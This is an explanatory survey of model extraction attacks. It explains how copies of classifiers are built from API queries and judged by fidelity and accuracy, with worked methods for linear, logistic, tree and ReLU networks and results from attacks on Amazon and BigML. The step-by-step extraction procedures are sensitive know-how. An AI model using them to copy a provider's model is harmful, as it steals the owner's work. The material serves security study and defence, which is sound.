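# Model extraction attacks: how closely a copy built from queries matches the original model

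## What a model extraction attack is and how a copy is judged

In a model extraction attack, someone builds a copy of a machine learning model by sending it inputs and using its answers, without access to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes). Many papers call this model stealing. The usual target is a model that a company has trained on its own data and keeps on its own servers. Customers send it inputs and receive predictions through a prediction API, often for a fee. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration against commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which both sold this kind of hosting, and then rebuilt the models using only the answers.

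The model under attack is called the victim model, and a query is one input sent to it together with the answer it returns. Queries cost money, and providers may cap them or cut off suspicious customers, so an attacker has a limited query budget. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. It compared this with a survey of deployed systems, some of which allowed fewer than 100 queries, though unlimited access was also common.

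The most obvious motive is money. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, as Tramèr and colleagues noted, and a heavy user could pay for just enough queries to make a copy and then use the copy for free. A competitor could sell access to the copy at a lower price than the original. Other attackers want a copy to prepare further attacks. On their own machine, they can read its weights and try any number of inputs unobserved, looking for a spam message that the filter lets through or for signs that a particular person's record was in the training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list training data recovery and the making of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model mislabels them) among the attacks that extraction makes possible. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction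 of Neural Networks*, call the commercial motive theft and the preparatory one reconnaissance. Theft mostly requires a copy that gives correct answers, while reconnaissance requires one that makes the same mistakes as the original.

### What comes back from a query

Most of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of $K$ labels. The inputs at which the label switches form its decision boundary, and copying a classifier's labels comes down to putting that boundary in the same place. A neural network classifier first computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and then turns them into probabilities, the confidence scores, with the softmax formula

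$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_i$. An API may reveal any part of this calculation. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer, shown here from least to most informative for an invented photograph and a classifier with four classes:

| Kind of answer | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and its score | cat 0.83 |
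| Top few scores (here two) | cat 0.83, fox 0.11 |
| All scores | cat 0.83, fox 0.11, dog 0.04, owl 0.02 |
| Logits | cat 3, fox 1, dog 0, owl −1 |

Anyone can compute each row of the table from the row below it, but not the reverse. Even the full list of scores doesn't determine the logits, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The attacker gains most in going from a bare label to a score. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, whereas a score changes continuously with the input, and for simple classifiers a precise score gives an equation in the unknown weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, report that every earlier paper comparing the two got better copies from scores than from labels. Some services also return explanations of their predictions, which can reveal even more.

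### Four goals, from hardest to easiest

Jagielski and colleagues set out four possible goals for a model extraction attack. The most demanding is exact extraction, a copy with the same architecture and weights as the original model. They include it only as a strawman, because for many networks no number of queries can achieve it.

The reason is easiest to see in networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies that output by a further weight $a$, so the unit contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$. Now multiply the input weights $w$ and the bias $b$ by some positive number $c$, and divide the output weight by $c$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $c>0$,

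$$\frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b).$$

With $w=2$, $b=-1$ and $a=3$, the input $x=1$ gives $3\times 1=3$. With $c=10$, the weights become 20, −10 and 0.3, and the same input gives $0.3\times 10=3$. The two networks also agree on every other input, so an attacker cannot use queries to determine which one is on the server. A change of weights that leaves every output unchanged is called a symmetry. Reordering the units within a layer is another symmetry. The victim model may also contain dead units, which never affect the output.

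Whether these are the only obstacles depends on the network. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a region of weight settings that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed a region of networks that have further, hidden symmetries even though none of their units is superfluous. Experiments in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest that randomly initialised networks are more likely to have hidden symmetries as they get deeper, and less likely as the input and the layers get wider together. These symmetries don't stop an attacker from copying the victim's behaviour, because networks related by a symmetry behave identically.

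The hardest goal that remains possible with queries is therefore functional equivalence, which means that the copy $\hat f$ satisfies $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. Some sources use the term more loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a functionally equivalent model as one that "achieves similar performance at the prediction task", a far weaker condition than agreement on every input.

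Fidelity relaxes "every possible input" to "inputs drawn from a stated distribution". For a distribution $D$ and agreement on labels, it is

$$\text{fidelity}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat f(x)=f(x)\right]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are test inputs drawn from $D$. The true labels appear nowhere in the formula. Task accuracy, the easiest goal, puts them back: it is the share of test inputs on which $\hat f(x_i)$ equals the correct label $y_i$, whatever the victim would have answered.

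### A copy that beats its victim

Accuracy and fidelity can rank two copies in opposite orders. Take a spam filter and ten emails, the first five spam (S) and the last five legitimate (L):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | | |
| Victim | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | S | S | S | 70% | |
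| Copy A | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | S | 90% | 80% |
| Copy B | S | S | S | S | S | L | S | S | S | S | 60% | 90% |

Copy A corrects two of the victim's three mistakes, which makes it the better spam filter but the worse replica. Copy B reproduces all three mistakes and adds one of its own, so it is more useful to an attacker who wants to know which legitimate emails the victim blocks. Part of any fidelity score comes from both models being right, so even a flawless filter built with no knowledge of the victim would score 70% fidelity here.

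The same thing happens with real models. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber copied a classifier of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset, with ten classes) that was right on 91.76% of test images. One copy, a larger network first trained on another image collection, reached 96.29% accuracy but only 91.95% fidelity. Two models with those accuracies must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 88.05% of the images, so the informative part of the fidelity score is small, at 3.9 percentage points. According to the paper's breakdown, the copy matched the original on about 98% of the images the original got right and about 19% of those it got wrong.

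For this reason, Oliynyk and colleagues, in their review of the 47 papers, recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity on the same test data, and always giving the victim model's accuracy. They found no measure that all 47 papers reported.

### The test inputs decide the score

Fidelity has no value until someone picks the distribution $D$. Tramèr and colleagues worked with two choices. Write $d(f(x),\hat f(x))$ for 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. Then

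$$R_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} d(f(x),\hat f(x)),\qquad R_{\text{unif}}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U} d(f(x),\hat f(x)).$$

The set $T$ contains realistic test data, similar to the victim's training data. The set $U$ contains inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, so the uniform error estimates the fraction of that space on which the two models disagree. Fidelity on either set is one minus the error on that set.

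Realistic data makes up a tiny part of the input space. An image whose pixels are all drawn at random looks like television static, and a loan application filled in at random may describe a nineteen-year-old with forty years of employment. A copy trained on photographs can therefore match the victim on photographs but differ from it on static. In one run by Tramèr and colleagues, a copy agreed with its victim on 98.17% of test inputs but 94.32% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Test error, the rate of disagreement on test inputs, is the right measure for a copy that will do the victim's ordinary job. A claim to have recovered the victim's whole function also requires the uniform error, the same rate on uniform inputs, though even a uniform error of zero on a sample doesn't prove that the two models are identical. If they agree on all of 10,000 random inputs, the sample size Tramèr and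 colleagues used, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of the input space.

Attackers can also misjudge their copies, since they often lack the victim's kind of data and have to test on what they have. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues trained one copy on images from an image generator. It agreed with the victim on 97.50% of held-out generated images but on 74.00% of the real test images. A second copy of the same model, trained on a harder collection of real photographs, agreed with the victim less often on the attacker's held-out images (83.48%) than on the test set (91.76%).

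Judging a copy made for reconnaissance requires another set of inputs, those near the decision boundary. The usual measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made against the copy that the victim model also misclassifies. Transferability depends heavily on how much the attacker may alter each input. Oliynyk and colleagues found limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.90 across a dozen papers, so the published scores are close to useless for comparing attacks.

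Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, favour testing on uniform inputs as well as test data whenever a paper claims functional recovery. Their example is a decision tree, a model that classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary test data may never reach some of its branches, so a copy can get those branches wrong without lowering its score. They also ask for fidelity as a curve against the number of queries. An attack that needs 45,000 queries is a different threat from one that reaches the same fidelity with 1,000, and the final fidelity alone does not show the difference. When Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber gave a copy the same architecture as their CIFAR-10 victim and the same kind of images, its fidelity was 50.39% after 1,000 queries, 79.93% after 10,000 and 90.61% after 45,000.

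### Training on answers, or solving for weights

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists substitute model training and equation solving as the two main ways to copy a model.

In the training route, the attacker uses the victim as a labelling service, sending it inputs and storing its outputs. The attacker then trains a new model on these input-output pairs, called the transfer set, treating the victim's outputs as correct. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, but they normally have the teacher's weights and training data, whereas an attacker has only its outputs.

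When the answers include scores, the student learns from the whole list of probabilities. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy

$$H=-\sum_{k} q_k\log \hat f(x)_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $\hat f(x)_k$ is the student's. Often the attacker first softens the victim's probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one; the number $T$ is the temperature. At $T=2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives the runners-up more say in training.

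Instead of training a copy to imitate the victim, an attacker can solve for the victim's weights. The attacker writes down the form of the victim's function, treats its weights as unknowns, and chooses queries whose answers determine them, up to symmetries. If this works, the copy agrees with the victim on random noise as well as on photographs. However, Jagielski and colleagues observe that an attacker seeking functional equivalence needs techniques made for one particular type of model, while training on answers works to some degree on almost any model that returns a prediction.

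## Solving for the parameters of simple classifiers

For a simple enough model, an attacker can skip the training and calculate the weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of its $d$ input features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and returns one label if the total

$$w\cdot x+b=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

is positive and the other label if it isn't. With two features, the decision boundary is a straight line. Linear classifiers are old but still in commercial use. Banks, for example, often face restrictions on nonlinear models because regulators want decisions that people can explain, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, point out.

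### Finding the boundary from labels

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who sends test messages to an account and sees only whether the filter blocks each one. The spammer's goal is to find the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, rather than to copy the filter. But when the features are continuous, Lowd and Meek's method also recovers the filter's weights in the process.

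Multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker can learn only the ratios between weights from the labels. The attacker can therefore set one weight to 1 or −1 and measure the others against it. Suppose the hidden classifier has $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$. The attacker starts with one input of each label, (1, 0) with a total of 2.5 and (−1, 1) with a total of −2.5.

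1. Turn the positive input into the negative one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. Here the first change, to (−1, 0), is enough. Only feature 1 differs between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its larger value gives the positive label, so $w_1$ is positive. Set it to 1.
2. Find where the label changes between those two inputs by repeatedly halving the interval. Eleven queries place the crossing, at $x_1=-0.25$, to within 0.001.
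3. Step back from the boundary by one unit, to (−1.25, 0). Because the attacker has set $w_1$ to 1, the total there is −1.
4. From that point, vary each remaining feature until the label changes. Feature 2 has to fall to −2. A change of −2 has raised the total by 1, so $w_2=-0.5$.

The crossing in step 2 also gives the bias, 0.25. The attacker now has weights (1, −0.5) and bias 0.25. These are the hidden classifier's parameters divided by two, so the boundary is exactly the same. Lowd and Meek proved that the method finds every weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and that the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so ten times the precision takes three or four more queries per feature.

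The halving in step 2 requires a feature that can take any value. For yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a word, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no fast general solution is known. For example, if a filter has large whole-number weights and one extra feature whose weight is below 1, the extra feature matters only if some subset of the other weights adds up to exactly the filter's threshold. Finding such a subset is a well-known hard problem.

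The spammer can succeed anyway. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them using a dictionary of 23,000 words. In over half of the runs that started, the attack found a disguise that changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. The median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other.

### One equation per query

Scores make the problem much easier. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also reports a confidence score, which it computes by putting the total through the sigmoid function:

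$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

The attacker knows the input $x$ and the returned probability $p$, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker can send all the queries in a single batch, because none depends on an earlier answer.

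For the same hidden classifier, three queries are enough:

| Query | Unknowns | Score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Rounded score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $b$ | 0.6225 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | $w_1+b$ | 0.9241 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | $w_2+b$ | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives $b=0.5$, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$, this time with the correct scale. The queries contain only zeros and ones, so the method now also works with yes-or-no features.

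If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the same subtraction gives $b=0.490$, $w_1=1.953$ and $w_2=-0.979$. The boundary barely moves, and the copy and the original disagree on about 0.04% of the square where both features are between −1 and 1. Rounding leaves the total more uncertain far from the boundary. A reported score of 0.50 means the total is between −0.02 and 0.02, whereas 0.99 could mean anything from 4.18 to 5.29, and 1.00 sets no upper limit on the total. An attacker who receives rounded scores should therefore query close to the boundary, or collect more equations than necessary and find the weights that fit them best.

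Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regression models trained on six two-class datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tried, realistic or random, and the scores differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more records doesn't protect a model.

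A counterfactual explanation can reveal even more than a score. It is the nearest input that would have received the other label, such as a rejected loan application with the smallest change that would get it approved. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, the shortest path from the query to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction gives the weights. In the example, a query at (1, 0) would return (0, 0.5). The difference between the two points is (1, −0.5), which is half the weight vector, and the bias follows because the returned point is on the boundary. Otto and colleagues proved that one such query is enough to locate the boundary, however many features there are. If the service measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the explanation may change only one feature, and their bound rises to $d+1$ queries.

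### More classes and a small neural network

With more than two classes, the usual extension is softmax regression, which has separate weights and a bias for each class and uses the softmax formula to turn each class's total into a probability. Tramèr and colleagues trained one such victim model to predict a person's race, in five categories, from 105 features of census data. It had $5\times(105+1)=530$ unknowns, and each query returned five probabilities.

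They treated these answers as nonlinear equations and solved them numerically, adjusting a first guess at the weights to reduce the mismatch with the victim's answers (the loss). This is the same procedure as training on answers, except that the copy has exactly the victim's form, so some setting of its weights makes the mismatch zero. For softmax regression with a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the solver can't get stuck elsewhere. The copy agreed with the victim on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of uniformly random inputs after 265 queries, and on all of them after 530.

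An attacker could do better still. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(w_i-w_j)\cdot x+(b_i-b_j),$$

and this is linear again. With precise scores, 106 queries would therefore be enough. They determine only the differences between the classes' weights, but the probabilities depend on nothing else.

No such shortcut works for a neural network. The network in this experiment had a hidden layer of 20 units between the census features and the softmax, which gives $20\times(105+1)+5\times(20+1)=2{,}225$ unknowns. Its loss can have many minima, and the solver may stop at one where the copy does not exactly match the original's answers to the queries.

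| Queries to the network | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Even the smallest of these query sets returned 5,560 probabilities, more than twice the number of unknowns, yet the copy disagreed with the original on one random input in 18. So for a network, an attacker can't work out how many queries are needed by counting equations. Tramèr and colleagues did reach 100% agreement on the inputs they tested by using more queries, an average of 54,100 across networks of this size trained on several datasets.

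The largest model they copied was a softmax regression with 412,160 weights that recognised the faces of 40 people. They used 41,216 queries, one for every ten weights, and got a copy whose probabilities were off by about 0.001. The copy was accurate enough for them to reconstruct the faces in the training pictures from its weights, and the results looked the same as reconstructions from the original model. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

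Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so the unknowns include training data. Tramèr and colleagues built a kernel logistic regression model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. They solved for the pixels along with the weights and recovered images that resembled the originals. None of the commercial services they reviewed offered this kind of model.

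### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each input into a leaf, which holds a label and a score. The score is constant within a leaf and jumps at its edges, so the attacker has no smooth formula to invert. Tramèr and colleagues used the scores to identify the leaves. If one input returns "yes, 0.8312" and another returns "yes, 0.7944", they must have reached different leaves.

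Their example is a tree that classifies objects by size, from 0 to 100, and colour:

1. Query an arbitrary input, say a red object of size 50, and note the tag that comes back.
2. Change only the size. Sizes 0 and 100 return different tags, so the tree must test size. Repeated halving shows that the tag changes at 40 and at 60, so this leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60.
3. Change only the colour, trying each one. Only red returns the original tag, so the leaf also requires red.
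4. Steps 2 and 3 have turned up inputs that belong to other leaves. Repeat the procedure from each of them until no unexplored leaf remains.

The attack produces a full list of rules, one per leaf. It fails where neighbouring leaves share both a label and a score, because the attacker sees no change when moving from one to the other. One tree, which predicted how people like their steak cooked, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct label and score pairs, and the copy agreed with it on 92.45% of test inputs and 86.40% of random ones.

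A second version of the attack got around most of this by leaving features blank. BigML accepted incomplete inputs, and when a test in the tree needed a missing feature, the service returned an answer for that point in the tree. An attacker could start with every feature blank, fill in one at a time to see which one the first test used, and then work down the tree. This version copied the steak tree perfectly with 4,013 queries. Tramèr and colleagues also tried it on eight trees that real customers had trained and placed in BigML's public gallery. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.65% of both test and random inputs. For these trials, they downloaded the trees and imitated the service's answers on their own machine.

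One of the eight was a spam filter. The copy made by the first version of the attack agreed with it on 100% of random inputs but only 87.20% of real emails. The neural network showed the opposite pattern. Random inputs probably miss the leaves where ordinary emails end up, so a copy can match the original on every random input and still be a poor one.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, object that it is a strong assumption that an attacker can identify leaves in this way. Without it, attacks need more queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, trained copies of trees from labels alone. For a tree that predicted income, they needed 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for the path-finding attack. Their copy was 80.2% accurate and the original 81.2%, but they didn't report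 how often the two agreed.

Khouna and colleagues get an exact copy from counterfactual explanations. They query the centre of a region and ask for the nearest input inside it that has a different label. If there is one, they split the region where the two inputs differ and repeat on each part. If there isn't, the whole region has a single label. They prove that the final copy agrees with the victim on every input. The proof also covers random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and which Tramèr and colleagues had expected to be harder to copy. However, the service has to find the true nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker names, which is a demanding requirement for a commercial API. The attack can also need many queries in the worst case, on the order of $10^5$ for a tree with ten splits on each of five features.

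### Tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's servers, and they informed the companies in February 2016.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census income | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Loan risk | 1,150 | 631 s |
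| BigML | Decision tree | Steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

All four copies agreed with the original models on 100% of tested inputs. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the income model cost 15 cents to copy. The digits model has ten classes and 64 features, so copying it took 650 queries, one for each of its $10\times(64+1)$ unknowns.

The income model took more work because Amazon transformed the inputs before classifying them. It divided each numerical feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers found the edges of the bins by varying one feature until the score jumped. They then left features blank again. Amazon treated a missing feature as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with one unknown weight. When Amazon's documentation didn't specify a setting, they guessed it, extracted a copy and checked whether the copy matched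 the original.

The researchers trained the target models themselves, so they could choose the settings, and on BigML they could compare the copied tree with the real one. Amazon hid a model's weights even from its owner, so the evidence there is limited to agreement between the copy and the original on the inputs the researchers tried. The tests used the real APIs at real prices but don't show how either company would have reacted to a stranger copying a paying customer's model.

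### Returning labels only

An obvious defence is to return only labels, without scores. A two-class label contains at most one bit of information, while Amazon's scores had 16 significant digits, or about 53 bits. When Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence, the Lowd–Meek search still copied their two-class logistic regressions, but it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations.

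They also tried a method that they call adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a copy on a first batch of random queries, looks for inputs that the copy is least certain about, sends those to the victim, retrains, and repeats. These inputs are close to the copy's current boundary, where a label is most informative. The averages were:

| Victim | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement from labels |
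|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | Over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% test, 98.24% random |

Without the scores, copying the regressions took 20 to 100 times as many queries but was still possible. The network was somewhat harder to copy. Even 108,200 labels gave a worse copy than 5,410 sets of scores, and choosing queries near the boundary was hardly better than choosing them at random. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker making that many queries would save money compared with paying for predictions.

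Rounding the scores is a milder defence, and it was less effective. For softmax regressions, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it was still far more effective than an attack using only labels. Several of the decision trees were more sensitive, because rounding makes more leaves indistinguishable. Rounding to three or four decimals was enough to spoil the copies of those trees.

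Later attacks needed fewer labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept track of all the weight settings that fit the labels so far and chose each query to shrink that set quickly. With 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price, they recovered a linear classifier with 64 features to within 0.0001 (the distance between the original and copied weight vectors, each scaled to length 1). That is about 14 labels per weight, which leaves little room for improvement, since each label gives at most one bit of information and specifying a number to one part in 10,000 takes about 13 bits.

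The attack still succeeded when the service deliberately flipped 40% of its labels at random. It took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. A service that is wrong this often is also of little use to its customers. A subtler defence draws a slightly different classifier for each query, so that answers near the boundary become random while the rest stay reliable. This defeated the attacks that search near the boundary, but not a cruder one, in which the attacker queries random inputs, adds up those with positive labels and subtracts those with negative labels. The sum points in roughly the direction of the weights, but getting within 0.001 took around ten million queries.

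*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports an attack on a logistic regression that predicts income from 68 features. A copy trained on labels for 1,000 randomly chosen records gave different predictions from the original on 2.4% of held-out records. Choosing the records where the copy's predictions were least certain reduced this to 0.6%, and 5,000 labels chosen this way reduced it to 0.02%. If the service had returned precise scores, 69 queries would have been enough to calculate every weight.

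### Guessing the wrong kind of model

Equation solving requires the attacker to know the form of the equations. An attacker who is unsure can try several kinds of model on the same answers and keep the one that best predicts other answers held back for testing. But if none of them is the right kind, the copy is worse and takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied their softmax regression for the census data a second time, as if they didn't know the model's type, using a network with 1,000 hidden units. This copy had 111,005 weights, compared with the victim's 530. With ten times as many queries as the first copy, it agreed with the victim on 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01. The first copy, which was the right kind of model, had matched every label, with probabilities accurate to one part in ten million.

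When the model is small and its type is known, these attacks recover nearly the whole function for a few dollars at most, at 2016 prices. The experiments don't show that this is possible for deep networks. The largest neural network attacked had a single hidden layer and 2,225 weights, and even at that depth the solver was no longer guaranteed to find the right answer.

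## Recovering the weights of ReLU networks

An attacker can work out the weights of a ReLU network one hidden unit at a time, instead of all at once, because the network is piecewise linear. Each unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly. The inputs at which a unit switches are its critical points. For a unit in the first layer, they satisfy $w\cdot x+b=0$, which describes a line if the input has two coordinates and a flat surface if it has more. An attacker who can locate that surface knows the unit's weights and bias, apart from their scale and sign.

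Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into a practical attack on networks with one hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended it to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, sees their encrypted versions and works out the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack, but nobody designs neural networks to withstand it. Much of the later work has appeared at cryptography conferences such as CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT.

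### One unit, step by step

Suppose the victim model has two inputs and one hidden unit, and returns its raw output:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-6x_2+1.5).$$

The attacker knows that there is one ReLU unit but none of the numbers.

1. Search along a line for a critical point. On the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output starts at 3 and falls at a rate of 12. At the far end it is 0 and flat. The two straight pieces, $3-12t$ and $0$, would meet at $t=0.25$. A query at (0, 0.25) returns 0, as predicted, so the unit switches there. A different answer would have meant that the line had more than one kink, and the attacker would have split it and tried again on each part.
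2. Measure how much the slope changes at that point in each input direction. For a direction $\Delta$ and a small step $\epsilon$, the change is

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $f(x)=0$, the queries give:

| Direction | Output one step forward | Output one step back | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $x_1$ | 0.06 | 0 | 6 |
| Along $x_2$ | 0 | 0.12 | 12 |
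| Along both together | 0 | 0.06 | 6 |

3. Read off the weights. The first two rows show that the second weight is twice as large as the first. If they had the same sign, the third row would be 6 + 12 = 18. It is 6, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to (1, −2).
4. Get the bias from the critical point. The sum must be zero there, so $0-2\times 0.25+b=0$ and $b=0.5$.
5. Settle the sign. The weights (1, −2) with bias 0.5 and the weights (−1, 2) with bias −0.5 describe the same line, but opposite sides of it are active. Here the output is 3 at (0, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so the unit is active on the side of (0, 0), and the first version is right.

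The slope along $x_1$ is 6 on the active side, so the output weight is 6. The copy is $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2+0.5)$, which equals the original for every input.

The other units in a larger network also affect the output, but they don't disturb step 2 because they are all linear close to the critical point. The change they cause one step forward cancels the change they cause one step back. For an image with 784 pixels, the attacker measures 784 single directions and 783 sums of directions, with two queries each, so one critical point takes a little over 3,000 queries.

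The sign is harder to find in a larger network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, negating $z$ leaves the unit's kink the same and changes its output only by a linear function, which the other units' contributions can hide. The slope changes therefore give the unit's weights only up to a common factor that may be negative. Researchers call this the unit's signature.

### Removing a layer

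An attacker who has recovered the whole first layer can calculate its outputs for any input. Those outputs are the inputs to the remaining layers, so the attacker can repeat the attack on the next layer. The final layer has no ReLUs, so the attacker gets its weights by solving linear equations with the model's answers to earlier queries.

From the second layer on, the attacker can't set a layer's inputs freely, because they are the ReLU outputs of the layer before. These outputs are never negative, and some are zero around any given critical point, so the attacker can't measure the weights attached to them there. The attacker therefore combines measurements from several critical points of the same unit. Suppose one point gives the weights (1, −2, ?, 3) and another gives (2, −4, 5, ?). The first two weights have the same ratio in both, which suggests that the measurements come from one unit.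 Halving the second set then gives the full weights (1, −2, 2.5, 3).

The signs also become harder to recover. If each layer is much narrower than the one before, the attacker can still control a layer's inputs well enough to find the signs directly. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues had to try all $2^n$ combinations of signs for a layer of $n$ units, which is about a thousand for 10 units and about $10^{77}$ for 256.

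*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of units. The main method, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of the target unit. The attacker shifts the input slightly in a direction that changes this unit's sum a lot and the other units' sums as little as possible, then shifts it from the same point in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change on only when it is active, so the output should move further on the active side.

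Other units can distort the comparison. If the target unit adds 5 to the output on its active side while the others subtract 3, the output moves by 2 in that direction and by 3 in the other, so the attacker picks the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore decided each unit's sign by a vote over 200 critical points. They used separate methods for the first and last hidden layers.

### From one hidden layer to eight

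The published results differ in how much of the network the attack had to find by itself:

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Cost | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 1.2 million queries | Whole network, roughly |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 3.0 million queries, under an hour | Whole network |
| Carlini and colleagues | 40 and 20 units | 4,020 | 370,000 queries | Whole network |
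| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 units | 1.2 million | 32 minutes on 256 processor cores | Signs only |

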